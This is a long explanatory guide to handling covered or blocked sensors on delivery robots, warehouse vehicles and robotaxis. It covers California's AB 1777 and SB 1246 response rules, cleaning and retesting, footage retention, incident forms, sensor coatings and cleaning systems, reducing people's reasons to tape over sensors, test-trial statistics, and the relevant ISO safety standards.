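In a warehouse, the person to speak to about a covered sensor is usually a worker. A manager who only issues a warning may never learn that the worker taped over the scanner because loose packaging was stopping the vehicle twenty times a shift. The tape has to come off before the vehicle moves again, but the packaging also needs fixing, or workers will cover the scanner again.

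### Sending someone, and what California requires

Remote staff can't peel off tape, so a technician usually has to visit a robot with a covered sensor. The cover can also make the robot misjudge its position, and a technician who relies on the latest estimate may search the wrong street. The assistant should therefore pass on the robot's last reliable position and a recent picture of its surroundings.

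California law sets some requirements for this stage for driverless vehicles on the state's roads. AB 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies to give emergency officials a dedicated telephone line and a voice link on each vehicle. A person must answer calls on either one within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on 28 April 2026 that implement these duties, and the 30-second limits took effect on 1 July.

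The limits were not yet in force when a power cut hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Cortese's office says about 1,500 vehicles stalled, but the committee's figure is for stops, and one car can stop several times.

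A company that answers the telephone may still not send anyone to clear the road. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that companies had no duty to provide help at the scene, which could leave the work to local emergency crews. Conklin represents California's cities, which have an interest in shifting the cost of that work to the companies.

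Senator Cortese's bill, SB 1246, was meant to close this gap. The May 2026 version gave a company five minutes to move an obstructing vehicle that could be driven, and 30 minutes if it needed field staff or a tow truck. Both periods began when the obstruction was detected. The Assembly Transportation Committee objected that nobody can guarantee when a technician will get through city traffic, noting that drivers in Los Angeles lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion.

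This objection applies better to the 30-minute limit than to the five-minute one, which was for vehicles that didn't need a visit. But a covered sensor would have made it hard to decide which limit applied, because the car's wheels and brakes still work but its software may not let it drive until somebody removes the tape.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, after legislators removed both limits. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028, and GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces its final text.

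| Subject | Text of May 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable vehicle in the way | Move it within 5 minutes | No fixed time |
| Vehicle that needs staff or towing | Remove it within 30 minutes | Dispatch a technician immediately; the DMV will set guidelines for arrival times |
| Remote staff | At least one for every five passenger-service vehicles | Enough to respond immediately to every request for support |
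| Penalty for a slow response | $1,000 for a drivable vehicle after 5 minutes | Up to $5,000 for each breach of the dispatch rules |
| Penalty for interfering with an emergency | $10,000 | Up to $10,000 per vehicle after 30 minutes |

The operator must send a technician when a crash or other incident immobilises a vehicle, obstructs traffic or requires help at the scene. This should include a robotaxi stranded by tape over its lidar, even if no official has called. The technician must have the authority and the means to move or tow the vehicle.

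Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, says the new penalty applies after 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start only when an emergency official asks for a technician, so a car may already have been in the way for some time. A city or county also has to sue, and a court decides whether to impose a penalty and its size.

The court may take account of circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control. A stranger taping over a sensor might count, but that wouldn't explain why the company sent nobody for an hour. Dropping the fixed time limits was reasonable because technicians can get stuck in traffic. However, the public won't know how much the law requires until the DMV publishes its guidelines, which may not happen before July 2028.

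The legislature wrote these rules for driverless road vehicles. Operators of sidewalk robots could follow the same principle by sending someone as soon as they confirm that a sensor is covered, and by publishing how long their staff take to arrive.

### Cleaning, testing and returning to service

The technician should photograph the cover before touching it, because cleaning destroys most of the evidence of how it got there. Tape should be peeled off slowly, with one hand holding the sensor steady. The technician should wet dried mud before wiping it, since dry grit scratches. Some solvents cloud plastic windows or strip their coatings, so the technician should use only those the sensor's maker approves.

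Glue left behind by a sticker can still weaken a sensor. If the film of glue lets through 90% of the light, a lidar behind it loses only about 10% of its range, which nobody is likely to notice during a short drive, but each echo is 19% weaker. Measuring the echo from a standard target at a fixed distance is therefore a more sensitive test than looking at the window. On a camera, residue may cause low contrast or halos around lights.

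Restarting the robot can hide the fact that a camera is still slightly blurred. Some blockage detectors may compare each new picture with recent clean ones. If a restart deletes the clean pictures, the detector may treat slightly blurred ones as normal and raise no alarm. The operator should keep reference pictures from before the incident and compare them with new pictures from the cleaned camera.

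Pulling at tape can also turn a sensor in its mount. If a camera is off by one degree, its estimate of an object's position at 20 metres is wrong by about 35 centimetres. The usual sign is that outlines in the camera image no longer line up with the lidar points. The technician then has to recalibrate the sensors by measuring again how they are positioned relative to one another. If only a leaf or a splash of rain covered the sensor, a quick alignment check should be enough.

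The last test should take place at low speed, away from the public. Using only the cleaned sensor, the robot should detect an object in the area that the covering had blocked from view, and stop for it. If the other sensors are on, a good radar may compensate for a weak camera, and the test won't reveal the problem. A safety scanner needs the test its maker prescribes, carried out by someone authorised to return the vehicle to use.

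The person who signs the robot back into service should have seen the results. The California DMV says a company's safety case may describe how it tracks damage, inspections and return to service. If the same sensor triggers another alarm within the hour, the cleaning has probably failed or someone has covered it again.

Owners of driverless cars may have to do some of this themselves. California requires makers to explain to owners how the car will behave if a sensor is damaged and how to fix the problem. The rule mentions only damage, but a useful manual would also cover dirt and stickers.

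### Keeping and sharing footage

People who cover a robot's camera because they dislike being filmed have a fair complaint if the operator saves the footage and sends it to the police. That response confirms what they suspected about the robot, and it may also persuade neighbours who had no strong opinion before.

But deleting everything would also hurt people outside the company. Watson asked Waymo for the video of the attack on his car, and the company refused, saying he had no proper legal justification. Barmann reports that the police had classified the case as "malicious mischief" and couldn't seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo wanted to press charges. He doesn't explain why, but the classification may be the reason, since California mostly reserves search warrants for evidence of felonies.

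The company therefore controlled the main evidence of an attack on its passenger. It would be fairer to keep the recording whenever someone was hurt or threatened, and to give that person a copy with other people's faces blurred. The company could still refuse requests from anyone who was not involved.

California's rules for driverless vehicles give passers-by little privacy protection. The DMV defines personal information as data that a company could link to a vehicle's owner, lessee or passengers, excluding data the vehicle needs to operate safely. This definition does not cover someone filmed on the sidewalk, though general privacy law may still apply.

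In Britain and the European Union, data protection law covers any recording in which a person is identifiable. The operator needs a legal ground for keeping the recording and should delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose. A person in the recording can usually get a copy, normally within a month, although the operator may have to protect other people who appear in it.

The California rules require a deployed driverless car to record sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep it for three years. The requirement doesn't apply when a covered sensor makes a car stop without a collision, so the company has to decide what to save. For a minor incident, a short clip from just before the alarm until the robot is safe would usually be enough. Staff could delete it after a few weeks unless there is an injury, a claim or a police request.

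Operators can reduce the grievance further by not using face recognition and not posting clips to shame people. They should also log every recording they give to the police and publish the total. None of this will satisfy someone who objects to any cameras on the sidewalk, but it lets the person handling complaints give truthful, specific answers.

### The incident record

A short form is enough for most incidents. The entries below are made up, for a delivery robot with tape over a camera.

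| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, alarm at 14:32, back in service at 15:20 |
| Sensor | Front camera, whole view |
| How noticed | Blockage detection; an assistant confirmed it with the left camera |
| Robot's action | Stopped at the edge of the sidewalk; the assistant locked the motors |
| Minutes out of service | 48 |
| Cost | $30 for the visit and a $12 refund |
| Likely cause | Tape; a person was about a metre away when the view disappeared; motive unknown |
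| Harm | No injury or residue; less room on the sidewalk for 48 minutes |

The operator should record the cause as "tape", which the technician saw, and not "vandal", which is a guess. Minutes out of service should always be counted from the alarm to the robot's return to service. If one depot stops counting when the technician arrives, it will appear faster than the others even if it isn't.

Operators should record false alarms on the same form, with "no cover found" as the cause, so they can work out what share of alarms is genuine. They should also note how many hours the robots ran, because ten covered cameras in 1,000 hours is a far more frequent problem than ten in 100,000.

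The California DMV's form is useful for serious stops. On it, the DMV asks how many minutes a vehicle stood still before a person drove it, how staff tried to move it, and whether it was on railway tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. The DMV also asks whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilised within 50 metres of one another. If their sensors were covered, that could point to a shared cause, such as mud from the same puddle or one person taping over them.

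The state's figures probably don't show how often people cover sensors. Companies must report an immobilisation only when a vehicle stops in an active traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve or drive it. If a technician peels off a sticker and the car drives away by itself, the company may not have to report the stop. The Assembly Transportation Committee mentions the 2023 traffic cones as a cause of immobilisations, but its list of the details that companies must report doesn't include the cause.

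## Designing and testing a robot before it is deployed

An operator pays for a technician's visit every time somebody tapes over a camera. Designers can prevent some of those visits by making sensors harder to cover, removing some of people's reasons for covering them, and building in cleaning hardware. Most cleaning hardware would not remove a sticker, though, so designers also have to test what the robot does while a sensor is covered.

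### Placement, windows and coatings

Two sensors can back each other up only if they cover the same space and a single splash is unlikely to hit both. Four cameras, each with a 90-degree field of view, cover the full circle once. Covering every direction twice takes eight, and the extra four also need power, computing and cleaning. Mounting the two cameras of a pair far apart makes one splash less likely to hit both. However, their views then overlap only at some distance from the robot, so the space right beside it may need a separate short-range sensor.

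Recessing a lens keeps it cleaner but narrows its field of view. A small lens set 10 mm deep in the middle of a 40 mm opening has a field of view of about 127 degrees. At 20 mm deep, this falls to 90 degrees, and the lost edges are where its view overlapped with those of the neighbouring cameras. Recesses also collect snow and mud, and a sticker across the opening blocks the lens as completely as one on the glass.

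A visor can keep rain off a lidar without narrowing its view. Khajeh Hosseini, Basso and colleagues (2024), in *CFD Simulation of Visor for cleaning Autonomous Vehicle sensors*, used computer simulation to explore 100 designs for a roof-mounted lidar. The best completely deflected the headwind at high speed and stayed out of the lidar's field of view. A delivery robot moves at walking pace, so its visor would serve mainly as a small roof.

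The protective cover in front of a lidar also affects what the lidar can detect. Pao, Howorth and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives*, pointed a lidar through coated polycarbonate covers at a flat target 2.25 metres away. They measured how much of the target the lidar detected compared with no cover, then repeated the test with single drops of water on the cover. The coatings differed in contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a drop meets the surface. Water beads up more on a coating with a higher contact angle.

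| Type of coating | Contact angle | Target detected through the dry cover | Effect of a water drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-attracting | 57° | 87.3% | Second smallest |
| Almost water-repellent | 82° | 86.6% | Second largest |
| Water-repellent | 90° | 89.1% | Largest |
| Strongly water-repellent | 152° | 98.8% | Smallest |

The ordinary water-repellent coating performed worst with a drop on it, although companies sell many such coatings to keep surfaces clean. Water formed half-spheres on it, which bent the laser beams away from the target or trapped them. On the water-attracting cover, the drops spread out and obscured less, but in a separate test on an upright cover they took longer to slide off. The strongly repellent cover performed well mainly with small drops. All these tests used single drops, so they don't show which coating is best for a car in a downpour.

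In *UV-durable self-cleaning coatings for autonomous driving*, Lu, Zhao and Hellerman (2024) found that a repellent coating did help a camera. After simulated light rain, the picture was clearer through coated glass than through bare glass. The three work for PPG, which makes the coating. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the lidar test, because their coating was more repellent, with a contact angle of 115 degrees, and a camera uses light differently from a lidar. Designers need to test a coating on the sensor they plan to use it with.

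Coatings also wear off. When Lu and colleagues exposed their coating to artificial sunlight and damp, its contact angle fell below 50 degrees after 2,500 hours on glass but was still above 100 degrees after 3,000 hours on polycarbonate. Operators of robots with glass windows would have to budget for recoating.

### Cleaning systems

Washing removes thin dirt more reliably than thick or dried dirt. In *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2023) sprayed 3.5 grams of various mixtures onto a lidar window, then cleaned it with water and air for one second each. This cleared more than 96% of the area for three kinds of test dust at a concentration of 10%, even after the dust had dried under a heater for five minutes. It removed almost none of a 50% mixture of kaolin, a fine clay, even while the clay was wet. Drying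 lowered the cleaning rate for artificial bird droppings by about 62 percentage points.

A second wash helped a lot with several thicker mixtures. A robot could therefore wash as soon as it detects dirt, check the sensor, and wash again before calling a technician. The team measured the cleaned area from photographs, so a window that counts as 96% clean may still have a film that shortens the lidar's range.

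The weight of washing water matters more on a sidewalk robot than on a car. If each of twelve cameras needs 20 millilitres per wash, a litre of water is enough to wash them all four times and adds a kilogram to a robot that weighs about 38 kilograms. Washing only the sensors detected as blocked would make the water last longer.

Son and colleagues rate wipers as the most effective way to remove what the water leaves behind, but list their cost, appearance and uncertain durability as drawbacks. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Waymo and Uber have put sensors inside a housing with a small wiper. A wiper might push off a loose leaf, but it could jam on tape, smear wet paint or drag grit across the sensor's window.

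Blowing air across a lens avoids contact and needs no tank. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) describes a blower, built for less than €100, that can serve several cameras through tubes. In tests with one camera on a research car, a pedestrian-detection program detected the pedestrian in every frame when there was no rain. In rain, it did so in 8.3% of frames without the blower and 41.6% with it.

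The blower cost very little and gave five times as many detections, but the program still missed the pedestrian in most frames. The recordings lasted only 100 seconds per condition, and the rain may have changed between conditions. The blower ran on mains-voltage power from the car, and a small delivery robot might not have enough battery capacity for it. The alternatives that Sabry and colleagues list are more expensive. An ultrasonic cleaner, which shakes drops off the lens, costs more than €100 per camera, and the rain guards that film crews use can cost several thousand euros.

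A sensor-cleaning system that works on a parked vehicle may fail on a moving one. *Digital Methodology for Simulating Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Cleaning* (Shah, Pattankar and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which a lidar washer became much less effective above a certain vehicle speed. *Vehicle Self-Soiling from Exterior Cleaning Mechanisms* (Mane, Makam and colleagues, 2026) identifies a range of speeds at which mud washed off one part of a vehicle lands on others, such as the windscreen. A designer could program the system to wash the sensors one after another, so that they don't all lose their view at once.

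### Different sensor types and a check before moving

Some conditions are too much for any cleaning system. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), a test car followed close behind another on a wet road, and spray hit its windscreen faster than the cleaning system could clear it. The radar detected the vehicle ahead throughout. Thermal cameras, which record heat, also cope well with water. In *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a drop about 6 mm across left 90% of a thermal camera's response intact, so such a camera may not need a wiper, though tape would probably still blind it. Neither sensor can completely replace an ordinary camera, because neither can tell a red light from a green one.

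Many blockage checks work only while the robot is moving, so a robot needs a different check before it sets off. A safety scanner can test its own window. A camera could look for a printed pattern on the charging dock or a mark on the robot's own body, although a partial cover might leave the mark visible. If a sensor that protects people fails the check, the robot should not move. If it passes, the robot can drive the first few metres slowly while the other checks start working.

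False alarms can stop a working robot from starting. Suppose any of twelve cameras can prevent a start, and each wrongly fails the check once in 1,000 starts. About 1.2% of starts then fail needlessly, so a robot that starts 20 times a day gets stuck about every four days. If only the four cameras that watch the robot's path can prevent a start, this falls to about once in twelve days, but the designer then has to show that the robot can drive safely without the other eight.

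### Removing the reasons for covering a sensor

#### At work

Workers often bypass a safety device because it gets in the way of the job. ISO 14119 is the standard for interlocks, which stop a machine when somebody opens its guard. Its amendment, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2007), lets designers deal with bypassing by removing the foreseeable reason for it, which can mean giving the machine a safe and efficient operating mode for every foreseeable task. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a chapter on reducing "the motivation to defeat". The standard doesn't cover laser scanners on vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to them.

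DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, recommends removing the incentive to bypass protective devices, making bypassing difficult, and having the machine detect it. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) treats removing the incentive as the most important measure, and cites a study in which people had bypassed about 37% of protective devices, at least temporarily. Some of the machines already had a safe mode, but it blocked the worker's view or slowed the work, so a safe mode also has to be convenient.

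If a warehouse vehicle stops for loose packaging 20 times a shift and each stop takes a worker two minutes, the shift loses 40 minutes. Taping over the scanner seems to recover that time. Better packaging would remove most of the stops. A slow mode could shorten the rest by letting the vehicle creep past the obstruction while a trained worker walks beside it and holds down a button. DGUV says designers must make it hard or impossible to misuse such extra modes in regular operation, so the vehicle should stop when the worker releases the button.

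The guide also suggests having a machine's future operators help check whether they would have a reason to bypass its safeguards. This could reveal the packaging problem while the design is still cheap to change. DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* offers a web application for judging the incentive to bypass them. A German survey reported by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, linked managers' tolerance of frequent tampering to accidents.

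#### At home

An owner who tapes over a robot vacuum's cliff sensors wants it to clean a black rug. The robot's settings could instead let the owner mark the rug on its map and confirm that the room has no stairs. The robot would then ignore drop warnings only inside that area, and would respond to them again if it lost its position or somebody carried it to another floor. The owner could still mark the wrong room, so the robot should reject any area next to a drop it has already detected.

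The manufacturer can also make tape over a sensor easier to detect. ISO points out that the signal from a bypassed interlock stops changing, which a control system can monitor. But in a flat without stairs, even a clean cliff sensor may report floor all day. A dark strip on the charging dock would make a working sensor's signal change. If a sensor still reported floor as the robot crossed the strip, the robot could prompt the owner to check it.

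#### In the street

A stop button gives passers-by an easier way to halt a delivery robot than covering its camera, and it should be within reach of a child or a wheelchair user. The robot's identification number and a phone number for complaints can go beside the button. People worried about being filmed need to know whether the robot records, who can watch, and when the company deletes the recording. An accurate notice such as "Video kept for 24 hours unless there is an accident" would be more useful to them than a camera symbol.

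The effect of friendlier design is harder to judge. *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia* (Byrne, 2026) describes Orifice the Awebot, a robot with blond hair, blue eyes and a lolling tongue. The artist Madison Polidoro made it for an art installation, the Ministry of Awe, to promote peace between people and robots. An Uber Eats delivery robot steered around it on the sidewalk, but that is no evidence that a funny face keeps people from covering cameras. Kiwibot's robots also had faces, and people in Berkeley still interfered with them.

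An operator could test whether a friendlier design reduces interference by giving it to half its robots and randomly assigning both kinds to trips on the same routes. If people interfere with 1% of ordinary trips and the new design halves that rate, the test needs about 4,700 trips with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring the effect on sensor covering alone would take far more trips, because it is rarer. A stop button and an honest sign are worth having even if they don't reduce interference, since they also help people who would never interfere with a robot.

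### A test plan

Before anyone covers a real sensor, the test team should list every sensor on the robot, the space it monitors and what else monitors the same space. The team then chooses how much of each sensor's view to cover. The levels and stages below are suggested for a delivery robot.

| Stage | Covers | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Each sensor and each pair, at 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the view, solid and translucent | No unexplained failure to reach a safe state |
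| Closed site | A sample of the simulated cases, including the worst ones, with approved removable covers and soft dummies | Results agree with the simulation, and the acceptance target is met |
| People nearby | A few cases the robot has already handled reliably, at low speed, with a tester holding a stop control | No unsafe movement, and people understand what the robot is doing |

Simulation comes first because there are too many cases to test them all on a closed site. With four levels, two kinds of cover and three kinds of light, twelve cameras give 288 cases, and covering the cameras two at a time adds another 1,584. A computer can run all of these on recorded data. Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection toolkit can make a fault grow gradually from mild to extreme, and it labels every altered frame, so the team can measure exactly how long the software took to detect the fault.

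Most of the toolkit's severity settings are rough estimates, so the team has to compare them with real dirt. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* shows one way to do this. The researchers drove through muddy ground in Nevada, and after one day the front lidar detected almost nothing. They then put mud on a lidar cover until visibility was as poor as after the drive, and measured how well the lidar detected a 1.5-metre square target. The number of lidar points fell by up to 99.9%. A test of complete blockage is therefore realistic even for a robot that nobody tampers with.

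Mud applied by hand varies from one trial to the next. Gong (2026), in *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus*, presents a machine designed to make dust tests on car cameras more repeatable. Repeatable dirt is useful for comparing two software versions, but the test plan also needs variety, because dust on the street won't cover a sensor the same way every time.

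The team should record the same four measurements at every stage:

- the time from the first affected reading to the alarm
- the distance the robot travels before it reaches a safe state
- the number of false alarms with clean sensors, including in low sun, in fog and beside blank walls
- the time to recover after somebody removes the cover, and whether the robot moves before anyone has cleared it to do so

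The second measurement sets a limit on the first. The robot in the earlier braking example travels at 2.24 m/s and needs about 2.4 metres to stop. If its last clear reading showed six metres of empty sidewalk, it can travel 3.6 metres before braking, which gives it about 1.6 seconds to notice the cover. The real limit should be shorter, because somebody may step into those six metres after the sensor is covered.

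Remote assistants should not be told which trials involve a covered sensor, or they will look more carefully than usual. The people in the last stage should know that it is a test and have agreed to it. Dummies are better for testing whether the robot hits anyone, but people are needed to test whether bystanders notice the stop button, understand the robot's message or stand where the testers didn't expect.

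### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the robot fails a trial if it does not reach a safe state within the allowed distance. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. The exact figure is 0.99%, which supports a claim that the robot fails less than 1% of the time. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

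The word "independent" carries most of the weight. Suppose the team puts the same cover on the same camera ten times in the same afternoon light. If the software recognises the cover the first time, it will very probably recognise it the other nine times, so those trials add little information. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)r

where *m* is the number of repeats under each condition and *r* is how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 conditions, ten repeats of each and *r* = 0.5, the 300 trials are worth only about 55, and the bound rises to about 5.5%. If the repeats always agree, they are worth 30, and the bound is about 10%. The team would learn more from 300 different combinations of cover, light, speed and place.

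A robot that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row, so a team that starts again after every failure will eventually get a run with no failures, even if it changes nothing. The team should fix the number of trials in advance and report every attempt. If it changes the software after a failure, the count for the new version starts at zero.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the size of the fleet and where the robots operate. Suppose 100 robots each run ten hours a day, and each has a sensor covered once every 1,000 hours of operation. That is one covered sensor a day across the fleet, so a 1% failure rate means three or four failures a year. That might be tolerable if the robots are moving slowly along a wide sidewalk, but not if they are crossing a road. The bound also applies only to the kinds of cover tested, so it may not hold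 if someone covers a sensor in another way.

### Which standard covers a strip of tape

Deliberately covering a sensor is hard to place in the safety standards for road vehicles, because each addresses part of the problem. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, and ISO 21448 addresses limitations such as mud on a working lidar. ISO/SAE 21434 addresses deliberate attacks, but as cybersecurity. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes it as a process for preventing cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life, and *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) notes that specific attacks are outside the standard's scope.

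When different teams apply these standards, they can all do their work properly without anyone testing a robot with two sensors covered within the same minute. The safety team may plan for mud, which usually builds up gradually, and leave tape to the security team because somebody put it there on purpose. The security team may look for threats to software and data, and leave tape to the safety team because it affects neither.

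ISO 21448 is probably the best standard for addressing covered sensors. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that it covers incomplete requirements as well as technical limitations. A specification that allows for mud but not for tape is arguably incomplete. The 2021 framework uses the ISO 21448 process to assess attacks on sensors. Designers start from the vehicle's specification, work out which functions would fail if someone interfered with particular sensors, change the design, and repeat. This works for tape because designers consider what the robot loses, whatever the cause.

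*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that companies need extra work to keep ISO 21448 consistent with ISO 26262, because ISO 21448 has its own terms and methods. It also criticises ISO 21448 as vague about how to turn an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a target for one component. A team therefore has to make its own case that, for example, a 1% failure rate for covered cameras is low enough, based on the speed, the surroundings and the likely harm.

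That argument belongs in a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, and *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) argues that a safety case is incomplete if it doesn't consider security. For factory trucks, ISO 3691-4 sets requirements for the functions that protect people. Whichever standard applies, the safety case can include a single hazard called "sensor covered, for any reason", with one named person responsible for it. The safety team would supply data on dirt, the security team would supply cases in which someone chooses where and when to cover a sensor, and the same trials would test both.
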